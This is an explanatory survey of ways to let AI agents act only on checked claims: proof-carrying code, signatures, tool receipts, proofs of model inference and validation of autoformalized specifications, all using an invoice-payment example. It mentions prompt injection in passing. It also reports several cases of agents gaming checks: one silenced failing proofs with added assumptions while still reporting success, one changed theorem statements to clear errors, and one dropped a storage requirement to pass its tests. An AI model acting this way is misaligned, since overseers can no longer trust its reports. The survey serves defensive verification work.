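# AI systems that act only on cryptographically and logically checked claims

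## What it means to act only on checked claims

Language models increasingly run as agents, programs in which the model calls tools that send messages, change files or move money. The model makes mistakes, and anyone who can get it to read their text, in an email or on a web page, may be able to redirect it. This attack is known as prompt injection. Training and monitoring can make bad actions rarer. Another line of work assumes the model is unreliable and builds a system around it that releases a claim or runs an action only after a separate program has accepted explicit evidence for it.

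Rhodes and Kang (2026) point out in *Proof of Execution* that a model can absorb a malicious instruction without any observable change. Containment therefore has to happen outside the model, between the proposed action and its effect.

Somebody first writes a *specification*, which states what must hold in a language a machine can check. A *proposer*, the untrusted part of the system and usually a language model, then puts forward a claim or an action. *Evidence* for the claim comes with it. A *checker*, ideally a small and simple program, accepts or rejects that evidence, and a *gate* lets the output or action through only if the checker has accepted.

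The arrangement fails if the proposer can reach the bank by a route that avoids the gate. It also fails if the proposer can weaken the statement being proved, because it can then satisfy the checker without doing the work. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites two cases of this second failure. In one, a coding agent silenced failing proofs by adding an assumption and still reported success. In the other, a model learned to insert an instruction to assume something false, from which any conclusion follows.

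### An invoice and its four claims

Suppose an agent pays a department's bills. An invoice for 1,200 euros arrives by email. The department has spent 700 euros of its 2,000-euro budget, and the agent proposes to pay the invoice.

Paying an invoice is one action, but it rests on several kinds of claims. A digital signature can support the claim that the supplier sent the invoice. A logical proof can settle whether the payment stays within the budget, because that is arithmetic. Checking that the invoice's fraud score came from the model the department agreed to use requires evidence about a computation that somebody else ran. No formula decides whether the goods that arrived match their description, so somebody has to judge.

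An agent could simply assert all four in a fluent paragraph. The gate ignores the paragraph and asks for the evidence.

### Finding a proof and checking one

The scheme would be pointless if the checker had to be as capable as the proposer. It can work because checking an argument is often far easier than finding it. Philipp gives a small example. Let x and y each be true or false, and impose four conditions:

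1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Suppose a program must decide whether four conditions can all hold: (1) at least one of x and y is true, (2) x is true or y is false, (3) x is false or y is true, and (4) at least one of x and y is false. If the program answers "yes", it can give values for x and y that anyone can try. If it answers "no", there is nothing to inspect unless it also writes out its reasons. Here the reasons take two lines, numbered after the conditions. Line 5 states that x must be true, by conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would fail. Line 6 is a contradiction, by line 5 and conditions 3 and 4, because x is true, so condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 fails. With millions of conditions, finding such lines may take a long search, but the checker doesn't have to search because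 each line names the earlier ones it depends on. Whether everything that is easy to check is also easy to find is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applies this asymmetry to operating systems, in a method called *proof-carrying code*. The kernel is the core of the operating system and can access all of the machine's memory. Applications gain speed by running some of their code inside it, such as a filter that picks out the network packets they want, but one stray write could corrupt everything. The kernel's designers therefore publish a safety policy that fixes which memory a guest program may read and write. The program's author constructs a proof that the program obeys the policy and sends it with the program. When the program arrives, the kernel derives from its instructions the exact statement that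 must be proved, which is roughly that from every permitted starting state, each read and each write lands on an allowed address. The kernel then checks that the enclosed proof proves that statement. If it does, the program runs at full speed with no further checks.

The author supplies the proof, but the kernel forms the statement to be proved, based on the program. If an attacker alters the program, the statement will very likely change too, and the old proof will no longer prove it. If an attacker alters both the program and the proof and the proof still passes the check, the altered program is also safe.

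Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for a packet filter. Their checker, about five pages of C, verified a proof in 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds. The filters ran roughly ten times faster than equivalents on a standard interpreter. In the case they plotted, the time saved matched the checking time after 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured. They saw generating the proofs automatically as the serious obstacle.

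A year later, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula compared the method with the usual alternative, a signature from a trusted author or compiler. Necula argued that signatures are a weak scheme because they depend on personal authority, and trusted people make errors and occasionally act in bad faith.

*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applied the idea to requests instead of programs and combined proofs with signatures. In its example, Alice wants to read a file on a server called Bob. Bob's security database holds three assumptions: Charlie is a trusted authority on which key belongs to whom, a certain key is Charlie's, and Alice may read the file. Alice sends a signed request, a signed certificate from Charlie that the key on the request is hers, and an argument that connects the two. Charlie's key signed the certificate, so Charlie vouches for Alice's key. Bob trusts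 Charlie about keys, so the key is Alice's. That key signed the request, so the request is Alice's, and she may read the file. Bob verifies the two signatures and then each step of the argument.

Appel and Felten wanted a logic in which any organisation could define its own rules of access. No algorithm can find a proof of every true statement in a logic that general, so a server could not always find the proof itself. In their system, whoever requests access must supply a proof, and the server only has to check it.

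*A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web* (Bauer, Schneider and Felten) applied the pattern to web pages. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer) extended it to data that mutually distrustful parties pass along in a shared computation. Among the AI versions, *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) attaches a proof to a system's output, while *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires one for every tool call. Language models now find many formal proofs, which removes much of the obstacle that Necula and Lee faced.

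### What a signature establishes

Most cryptographic evidence starts from a *hash*, a short fixed-length value that a public function computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same hash. A system can therefore check whether two documents are identical by comparing their hashes.

A *digital signature* ties data to a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to the Digital Signature Standard from NIST, the US standards agency, a signature provides assurance of the data's origin and integrity, as well as evidence that the recipient can show to a third party if the signer later denies having signed.

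A *commitment* fixes data without revealing it. A simple version hashes the data together with a secret random value and publishes the result. Later the author reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the data has not changed. In the invoice example, the firm that runs the fraud model can commit to the model's parameters on the day it signs the contract, which prevents it from quietly substituting a cheaper model later.

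A valid signature is good evidence for the first of the four claims. It shows that the supplier's key signed this invoice and that nobody has since changed the amount. But the supplier may have charged for goods it never sent, and a thief with the supplier's key can produce equally valid signatures. A second copy of the same email also passes the check, unless the specification requires that the invoice number be unpaid. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, points out that signatures authenticate origin but cannot prove in advance that an action will be correct, safe or compliant. Gabbay proposes attaching to the action a compact cryptographic proof that it satisfies a stated policy.

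Signatures and proofs also differ in who may produce them. A signature can be trusted only because of who holds the key, so the proposer must not hold it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that follows this rule. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, with hashes of its input and output. The language model has no key, so it cannot fabricate a receipt for a search that never happened. A formal proof may come from anyone, even the least trustworthy party, because its validity depends only on its steps.

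### The budget and the forgotten fee

A *formal proof* is a list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For the budget, the specification might require that the amount already spent plus the new payment be at most 2,000. With 700 already spent and a new payment of 1,200, the total is 1,900, so the proof is trivial and the gate allows the payment.

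Then the bank charges a 150-euro fee for the transfer. The department has now spent 2,050 euros.

Every component worked as designed. The checker accepted a correct proof of a true statement, but that statement left out the fee. In the field's terms, the specification was not *faithful*, meaning that it did not express what the people who wrote it intended. To repair it, they can require that spending, payment and fee together stay within 2,000 for every fee the bank might charge. If the bank's terms cap the fee at 150, no proof exists for a payment of 1,200, so the gate blocks it. A payment of 1,150 would just fit. Ciliberto and colleagues word the 2,000-euro budget in their own travel example to include fees. The repaired specification also depends on the bank keeping to its cap. The figure of 700 needs support too, because it goes out of date as soon as a colleague pays another bill.

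The fee example shows the difference between three notions that people easily confuse. *Soundness* means that a checker never accepts evidence for a false claim. The budget checker was sound throughout for the claim it checked. Many cryptographic checkers use random challenges and are sound only up to a small probability of error, which repetition can reduce. If one round accepts a false claim with probability at most one in three, forty independent rounds will all accept it with probability less than one in 10^19.

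*Completeness* means that every true claim in the checker's scope has evidence the checker would accept. A system needs some degree of completeness to be useful, because a checker that rejects everything is sound but never certifies a claim. Philipp deliberately gives up completeness. The checkers in that system may reject a correct certificate, which reduces coverage but never soundness, so readers can't infer from a "not certified" verdict whether the claim is true. Even a complete checker helps only if the proposer finds the evidence.

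The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Designers try to keep it small. In Appel and Felten's system, the proof-checking algorithm took 1,540 lines of code, and the rules of the logic, excluding arithmetic, took 46. The trusted base also includes the part that forms the statement to be proved, which can be much larger. In one commercial version of proof-carrying code, that part was 23,000 lines of C, and a single bug in it could lead to a valid proof of the wrong formula. Philipp attaches a manifest to each product listing what its user must still trust. For the whole system, the list includes the core of a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs), compilers, the small programs that read input files, and the human review of the specifications.

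### Computations and judgements

The fraud score raises a different problem, because the agent might have invented the number, or the firm that sells the scores might have run a cheaper model than the agreed one. The department could run the model again if it had the model and the hardware. Cryptography offers a substitute called a *succinct proof*, which lets a checker verify that a computation took place as stated without repeating it. *Sable* (2026) describes such a proof for language models. Its checker first compares a fingerprint of the model's parameters with the agreed commitment, so that a proof made for some other model fails before any heavy computation begins. It then verifies the cryptographic argument that the stated output follows from the stated input. Hardware can supply weaker evidence called an *attestation*, a signed report of which software is running. Rhodes and Kang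 note that attested software can still carry out an unauthorised sequence of actions.

A proof of computation establishes that a given model produced a given score from a given input, but the score may still be wrong. A fraud model trained on domestic suppliers may misjudge every foreign one, even though all its proofs are valid. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the input was the right invoice. To guarantee that, the specification has to tie the hash of the model's input to the hash of the document the supplier signed.

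Nothing of this kind is available for the goods. The department can instead appoint a judge in advance, perhaps a warehouse clerk or a fixed model with a fixed prompt, and agree that the judge's verdict counts. A checker can then confirm the clerk's signature or the model's run. This is useful, but it changes the claim from "the goods match" to "the appointed judge found that the goods match". *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which applies the proof-carrying pattern to scientific arguments, acknowledges the same gap. Its checker does not establish that the encoded claims are true, that the admitted evidence is accurate, or that the formal version is faithful to the prose. Since the payment needs all four claims, it can be no better supported than the weakest of them, which is likely to be the one about the goods.

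### The choices a designer faces

The systems introduced so far answer the same few questions differently.

| System | Object of the check | Evidence | Who produces it | When the check happens | What must be trusted | On rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code (Necula and Lee) | Action: running a program | Formal safety proof | The program's author | Before the program runs | Checker, statement generator, safety policy | The program does not run |
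| Proof-carrying authentication (Appel and Felten) | Action: an access request | Signatures joined by a proof | The requester, with signed certificates from others | Before access | Checker, keys, the server's assumptions | No access |
| Certified solver answers (Philipp) | Output: "no solution exists" | Step-by-step certificate | The untrusted solver | Before the answer counts | Proof-assistant core, compilers, file readers, reviewed specification | The answer carries no claim |
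| Proof-carrying output (Avni and colleagues) | Output: a decision under published rules | Formal proof, with a commitment on a ledger | The AI system | Before anyone acts on the output | Proof validator, inputs, specification | Nobody acts on the output |
| Tool receipts (*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*) | Output: claims about tool calls | Signed record of each call | The software that runs the tools | After the call | That software and its key | The claim counts as fabricated |
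| Proof of inference (*Sable*) | Computation: a model run | Succinct proof | Whoever runs the model | After the run | Cryptography, checker, agreed commitment | The output lacks valid evidence |
| Certificates of validity (Gabbay) | Action: any with a formal policy | Succinct proof that the policy holds | The agent or a separate prover | Before the action | Policy, its translation into equations, cryptography | The receiving system refuses the action |
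| Proof-carrying contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues) | Action: a tool call | Formal proof | The agent or a separate prover | Before the call | Checker, gate software, models of the tools | Nothing runs; the agent receives the reason |
| Proof of execution (Rhodes and Kang) | Action: a whole sequence | Signed, hash-linked records | The gateway and the recorder | Permission before each action, validation afterwards | Their keys, and a complete record | No certificate for the sequence |

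When a claim has to be checked depends largely on whether anyone can undo the act. A bank transfer is hard to recall, so the proof that it is within budget has to come before the transfer. A receipt cannot exist before the event it records, so it serves as evidence for the next decision or for an auditor.

A designer can also replace one kind of evidence with another. Appel and Felten describe a disk controller that is too limited to run a proof checker, so it accepts a signed statement from Bob that he has checked the proof. The controller then only has to verify one signature, but Bob becomes part of its trusted base.

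When a claim is rejected, the system needs a rule for how often the proposer may try again. An honest agent can use the reason for a refusal. If it learns that the budget proof failed, it can look for a cheaper transfer or ask for more money. A dishonest agent gains nothing by retrying a false claim if the checker is sound, but it can gain by retrying before an appointed judge. If a judge wrongly approves bad goods 5 times in 100, and each attempt is independent, an agent that may ask twenty times has a 64 percent chance of getting approval. In their travel example, Ciliberto and colleagues prevent this by recording the first verdict, so that the same question about the same evidence always returns the same answer.

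## Writing the specification the checker will use

The budget rule that left out the transfer fee was a mistake in translation. The department meant that it must not spend more than it has, and somebody turned this into a formula about two numbers. Whoever writes such a formula has to decide what counts as spending, which months the budget covers and whether a payment may bring spending exactly to the limit. The writer can leave these questions open in English but has to answer them in a formal language, and may do so without noticing.

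Language models increasingly write the specification through *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements. This is attractive because few people can write formal specifications, but it means the specification comes from the same kind of unreliable system that the checker was meant to guard against.

Programs can check parts of the translation, for instance whether the formula is grammatical or whether two formulas are equivalent. They can't compare a formula with what the department meant. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, treat the meaning of a request as the set of behaviours the user intends, and point out that only the user knows this set. The written requirement is evidence about it, often incomplete. (Whether the recorded 700 euros matches the bank account is a separate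 question, about the world.)

### Too loose and too strict

Let I be the set of behaviours the user intends and S the set the specification admits. For a program, a behaviour is a pair of an input and an output. The specification is correct only if S = I. Dai and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it admits nothing unintended (S ⊆ I) and "complete" if it excludes nothing intended (I ⊆ S). Both words describe the specification here, not the checker.

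One test problem asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the last position, counting from 0, at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, because 0 is smaller than 6. One faulty specification accepts the right position but also accepts −1 for every list, so a buggy program that never checks position 1 satisfies it. Another requires the result to be the position of a drop, so it rejects the correct answer, −1, for the list 1, 2, 3, which has no drop.

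When a checker must approve each action, a specification that is too strict usually gets noticed, because a valid invoice is rejected and the supplier complains. If the specification is too loose, the proof passes and nobody notices until money is missing. An agent that is trying to score well may also find the gap. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The database was useless, but it passed the tests that served as its specification.

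### How often translations go wrong

Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which means that some point x in the set has a value at least as large as the value at every point y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) shows a translation of this theorem into the proof assistant Lean that swaps the order, so that for every y there is some x with a value at least as large. That is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean accepts the statement and a prover can prove it, but it does not imply that the function has a maximum.

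A second faulty translation follows the English sentence word for word and so omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. Mathematicians reading the English supply that condition without thinking.

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that a leading autoformalizer changed the meaning of 19 percent of the statements it formalized from graduate-level analysis. They call this *semantic drift*.

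In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed, but two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted only 131 of these as faithful. Human reviewers checked the other 67 and confirmed by majority that 54 were wrong. An agent can get rid of an error message by changing what the theorem states. On average across versions of the agent, access to error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements that the judges rejected.

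Among systems that translated in a single attempt, many errors were crude. Zhang and colleagues list tautologies (statements that hold whatever the facts), placeholders that read "True", and *vacuous hypotheses* (conditions that nothing can satisfy). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) repeats an example from the FaithformBench benchmark, whose builders gave a translator the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable.

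Specifications for software have similar faults. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *claimcheck* that the team behind one benchmark for verified programs read its specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated.

Newer models do much better on the textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. Lean accepted 94.3 percent of Astra's translations and 96.0 percent of Opus's, and GPT-5.2, as the only judge, accepted 83.3 percent of the statements for each. A closer review of the 54 rejections found only 4 translation errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, nobody reviewed the accepted statements, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, so their true error rates are unknown.

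### Describing the specification blind

Amster and colleagues object to validating a specification by showing a model the requirement and the formula together and asking whether they match, because a model shown both is biased towards agreement. After reading a request to sort a list, it tends to find sorting in the formula. If the formula only requires the output to be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a reader who already knows the purpose can easily overlook that the formula allows items to be dropped.

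Their tool, claimcheck, therefore splits the work between two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives only the specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives only the requirement and this description, and decides whether they express the same guarantee. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but Haiku described a program that returns everything except the last element, and Sonnet flagged the difference.

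To test the method, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 labelled pairs of a requirement and a specification, 1,854 of them faithful. The specifications are contracts for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and theorem statements for the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Most defective pairs came from damaging a correct one, for instance by negating the theorem or changing a number. A judge could have scored well just by detecting edits, so the team also edited 1,029 of the faithful pairs in ways that preserve the meaning, such as adding a double negation. All 182 defective Dafny contracts still passed verification.

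The table shows the average of the percentage of faithful pairs the judge accepted and the percentage of defective pairs it caught.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge sees requirement and specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with the same list | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

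Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. claimcheck rejected 8 to 22 percent of the faithful pairs, depending on the language, while the single judge with the list rejected 14 to 34 percent. claimcheck caught 94.5 percent of the defective Dafny contracts but only 88.4 percent of the defective Lean statements, compared with 95.9 percent for the single judge on Lean. A designer who is more concerned about a loose specification than a delay might prefer the single judge for Lean.

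The judge's defect detection rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points when the first model could see the requirement. But splitting the work helps less with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call, and with the list it came within a point of a two-step version. The test may also be too easy, since more than four fifths of the defective statements in Isabelle and Rocq simply negate the theorem.

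### Translating there and back

claimcheck ends with a model's opinion. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, end with a solver instead. A model turns a rule into a formula, turns the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. An SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether any values satisfy certain logical and arithmetic conditions, then looks for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. If none exists, they are equivalent. If the solver finds one, a model examines all four texts, names the earliest step that changed the meaning, and repairs that step. The system allows three rounds of repair.

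The test covered 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, repair raised the share of traffic rules with equivalent formulas from 44.7 to 85.3 percent. GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing errors. It attributed them to the first translation in 83 percent of the rounds on traffic rules, mostly because of an instruction in the prompt to look there first. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 90.7 percent of the traffic rules passed.

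These rates measure agreement between two formulas, and the solver does not compare either one with the statute. If the back-translation and the final translation are both accurate, the check passes even if the original formula is wrong. For example, if the first translation drops an exception, an accurate back-translation will omit it too, and the second formula will match the first. Repair can also hide an error in the original formula. Claude attributed 55 percent of the traffic faults and 60 percent of the wildlife faults to the final translation, and repairing that step leaves the original formula unchanged.

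Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses a repeated error. As a partial remedy, they had a small language model compare each statute with its back-translation. Across their experiments, the model flagged about 16 percent of the rules that had passed the check and 29 percent of those that had failed. One of the team also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful. In this small sample, the check caught three of the four imperfect formulas, but 8 of the 11 formulas it rejected were fully faithful.

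### Changing the language

Asking the same model repeatedly helps little if it keeps making the same mistake. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash 30 times to specify the list function. Eight answers wrongly allowed −1 in every case and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the faulty version.

Dai and colleagues try to break the pattern by making the model write in two artificial languages built from different pieces. They collect ten draft specifications and cut each into fragments, which become the vocabulary of the new languages. A solver picks the cuts so that both languages can express every draft, but never with the same structure. The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language. They call such a pair of languages *contrapuntal*, after musical counterpoint.

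They tested the method on programming problems from HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with and without extended reasoning. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs, with some allowance for solver time-outs, and caught every buggy program in the test set. On HumanEval+, between 52 and 81 percent of the accepted specifications were correct, compared with 42 to 70 percent under voting. On LiveCodeBench, 50 to 69 percent were correct, compared with 28 to 61 percent under voting. This is a clear improvement, but a gate that relied on the method would still use a faulty specification in about a fifth to a half of cases.

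The method also accepted a specification for only 30 percent of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73 and 49 percent. Many of the method's rejections were justified, because the drafts contained a correct specification for only 39 and 13 percent of the tasks.

Changing the language made shared errors less common but did not eliminate them. When two HumanEval+ specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2 percent of the time if both were written in one ordinary language, and 21.9 percent of the time if one was written in each of the two artificial languages.

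### Comparing consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh test a formal statement by checking what it implies. A model reads the English and generates probes, which are smaller claims that a faithful translation should or should not imply. Lean then tries to prove each implication. On a benchmark of statements altered by fixed rules, their best version caught 89.6 percent of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a single model judge caught 63.3 percent and back-translation caught 58.9 percent. They also used the score to choose among four candidate translations, and prompted the model again if all four scored poorly. This reduced the share of translations that drifted from the English meaning from 19.4 to 10.3 percent.

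The method's definition of equivalence is too loose. It counts two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove each from the other, and any two true theorems pass that test, because a proof may ignore its premise. The trivial version of the maximum theorem therefore counts as faithful, and the method can distinguish it from the intended theorem only because each proof attempt stops after 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues guard against this in their own equivalence test by checking that each proof uses its premise. The traffic rules don't raise the problem, because a driver may or may not comply with them, so formulas that describe different conduct will disagree in some case.

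### Showing the author a case

Sometimes the requirement itself has two readings. In one HumanEval+ task, the program must check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the task description doesn't cover empty words. Eight of ten specifications in one of the artificial languages required the answer "no" for an empty word, while all ten in the other required "yes". Both readings fit the text, so somebody has to ask the author which one was meant.

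A concrete case is usually easier to judge than a formula. If one version of the budget rule counts the fee and another doesn't, a solver can find a case where they differ, such as 700 euros already spent, a payment of 1,200 and a fee of 150. An accountant who knows no formal logic can then decide whether the agent should make that payment.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built this step into a tool called Monty, which translates statements about Java programs. Monty works as follows:

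1. A model proposes five formal versions of the statement.
2. A test generator runs the program and sorts the versions into those that hold for it and those that fail.
3. A model describes each version in English, and a judge checks clause by clause whether the description covers the original and adds nothing. Monty discards versions with low scores.
4. If a good version remains in each group, Monty searches for an input on which they differ and asks the author about it.

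One statement was that after an element is inserted into a list, the value at that position will be the inserted element. The two remaining versions differed only when the element was null, Java's marker for a missing object.

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 statements from 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416, Qwen2.5-Coder's first answer was right for 75.0 percent of the statements. When Monty returned an answer, it was right 91.6 percent of the time. When the model had proposed at least one correct version, Monty selected a correct one 93.2 percent of the time. Stronger models gained less. On a subset of 96 statements, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 95.6 percent with GPT-5.5 and from 90.6 to 92.6 percent with Claude Opus 4.8. Deliberately false statements were much harder, and with the open model GPT-oss, only 61.3 percent of Monty's answers to them were right, perhaps because models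 are biased toward assertions that look valid.

Liu and colleagues replaced the real author with a program that already knew the correct version, and on the main set the question came up in only 9 of the 416 tasks. The results are therefore mostly evidence for the filtering. The method also depends on good candidates. If every version of the budget rule leaves out the fee, Monty can't produce a question about fees.

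### What a rejection is worth

All these checks make mistakes, and how much a rejection means depends on how many of the specifications were wrong to begin with. Zhang and colleagues give the relation. Let e be the share of specifications that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the reviewers miss, and f the share of good ones that they reject. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

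e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose the reviewers miss 10 percent of the wrong statements and reject 10 percent of the good ones. If 19 percent of 1,000 statements are wrong, as in the pilot study on analysis, the reviewers catch 171 of the 190 wrong statements and also reject 81 of the 810 good ones, so about 68 percent of the rejected statements are wrong. If only 2 percent are wrong, the reviewers catch 18 of the 20 wrong statements and reject 98 of the 980 good ones, so only about 16 percent of the rejected statements are wrong.

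The reviewers are equally accurate in both cases. They miss fewer errors in the second, with 2 among 884 accepted statements compared with 19 among 748 in the first. But five out of six rejections in the second case are false alarms, so people who investigate them may stop taking them seriously. This may already be happening with GPT-5.2 as a judge of newer models, where only 4 of its 54 rejections turned out to be translation errors.

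A second reviewer helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7 percent of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted in the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating that agreement as independent confirmation, because different models tend to make related errors.

### When proofs become cheap

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing specifications and choosing assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their example is persuasive. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several processes is correct, somebody must decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived, that no process can block the others, or only that the program never corrupts memory. Somebody must also decide whether to assume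 that the computer can run out of memory, and a prover can't make these choices. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, likewise told Lorica that the work may shift towards writing specifications and checking whether they capture what people want.

The newest models make few errors, however, so translation may soon be a minor problem for textbook theorems, where the author has already decided what to say. The department's budget rule is different because nobody had thought about the fee.

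A good specification can also let an agent work more freely. Lorica describes lean-zip, a data compression program that AI agents repeatedly rewrote to make it faster. After each change, Lean checked a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. In one benchmark, the program compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a version written in Rust took 5.77. A similar requirement for the database, that users can later read back whatever they store, would have ruled out the agent's shortcut. On its own, though, the property proved for lean-zip doesn't require any compression, since a program that copies its input unchanged also satisfies it.

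## Signing sources, tool results and records of actions

A proof that a payment fits the budget depends on the figure of 700 euros already spent. If the agent made that figure up, the proof is still valid but doesn't show that the payment fits the budget. So the gate also needs evidence of where its facts came from, and most of that evidence consists of signatures. How far a signature can be trusted depends on what the signer hashed, who holds the key and what a verifier can recompute.

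### A signed invoice

The supplier signs a hash of the invoice file. The department's checker recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the supplier's public key to test the signature against it. The checker must also verify that this key belongs to the supplier. It usually relies on a certificate, which is a statement of who owns the key, signed by an organisation called a *certificate authority*.

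C2PA, an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, uses the same parts in its standard for the provenance of photographs and other media. In the example in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a camera records assertions about itself, adds hashes that tie them to the photograph, and signs the package. A file is "valid" if the signature matches and the key was in force, and "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an approved authority. C2PA (2025) acknowledges in a white paper that neither verdict establishes that the assertions are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of a valid signed claim of human authorship on an image that an AI model made.

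A signature protects only the data that the signer hashed. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. A certified validator displayed the false location without a warning because the phone leaves location data out of the hash. Similarly, if an invoice signature covered the amount but not the bank account, someone could change the account without invalidating the signature.

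### Receipts for tool calls

The 700 euros come from a tool, the department's accounting system. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes NabaOS, a system in which each tool call has a receipt. The receipt holds an ID, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as amounts. The software that runs the tools signs the receipt with an HMAC, a short code computed from the data and a secret key, and later checks the receipt by recomputing the code with the same key.

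The published signature formula covers the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the number of results and the extracted facts, although the paper says that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone who can edit stored receipts could therefore change a count unnoticed, unless the verifier extracts it again from output that matches the hash.

The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID. It must label each claim in its answer by how it knows it, in categories adapted from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy, and name the receipt it relies on. A verification program then treats each kind of claim differently:

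| Basis of the claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | "The department made three payments this month." | The receipt exists, its signature verifies, and the count and facts match |
| Inference | "The supplier seems short of cash." | The receipts contain the facts the inference starts from |
| Comparison | "This invoice resembles the last one." | The comparison is valid |
| Testimony | "The supplier's website promises delivery in five days." | The agent fetched that page |
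| Absence | "Nobody has paid this invoice number before." | The search returned nothing |
| None | "Prices will probably rise." | None; the program flags the claim |

The test set contained 1,800 agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of them with an inserted falsehood. NabaOS caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3 percent of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6 percent of wrong counts. It did worst on invented web sources, at 78.4 percent. It wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean responses. Checking a response against receipts took under 15 milliseconds. For agents whose tool calls it doesn't control, the system also fetches cited pages again, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. Asking the model twice and flagging the differences caught 45 percent and took 3 to 5 seconds.

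The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but it tested six types of falsehood in equal numbers, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87 percent. The inserted errors may also be easier to detect than real ones. Part of the method also depends on the model labeling its claims honestly, since some guesses labeled as observations can pass its checks. The system treats everything in an unlabeled response as unsupported, and 8 to 15 percent of responses had no labels, depending on the model.

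### Who can check a receipt

An HMAC uses the same key to create a signature and to check it, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is fine inside the department, but in a dispute with the supplier, the department must either ask the supplier to take its word or hand over the key. Once the supplier has the key, either side could have written the receipt.

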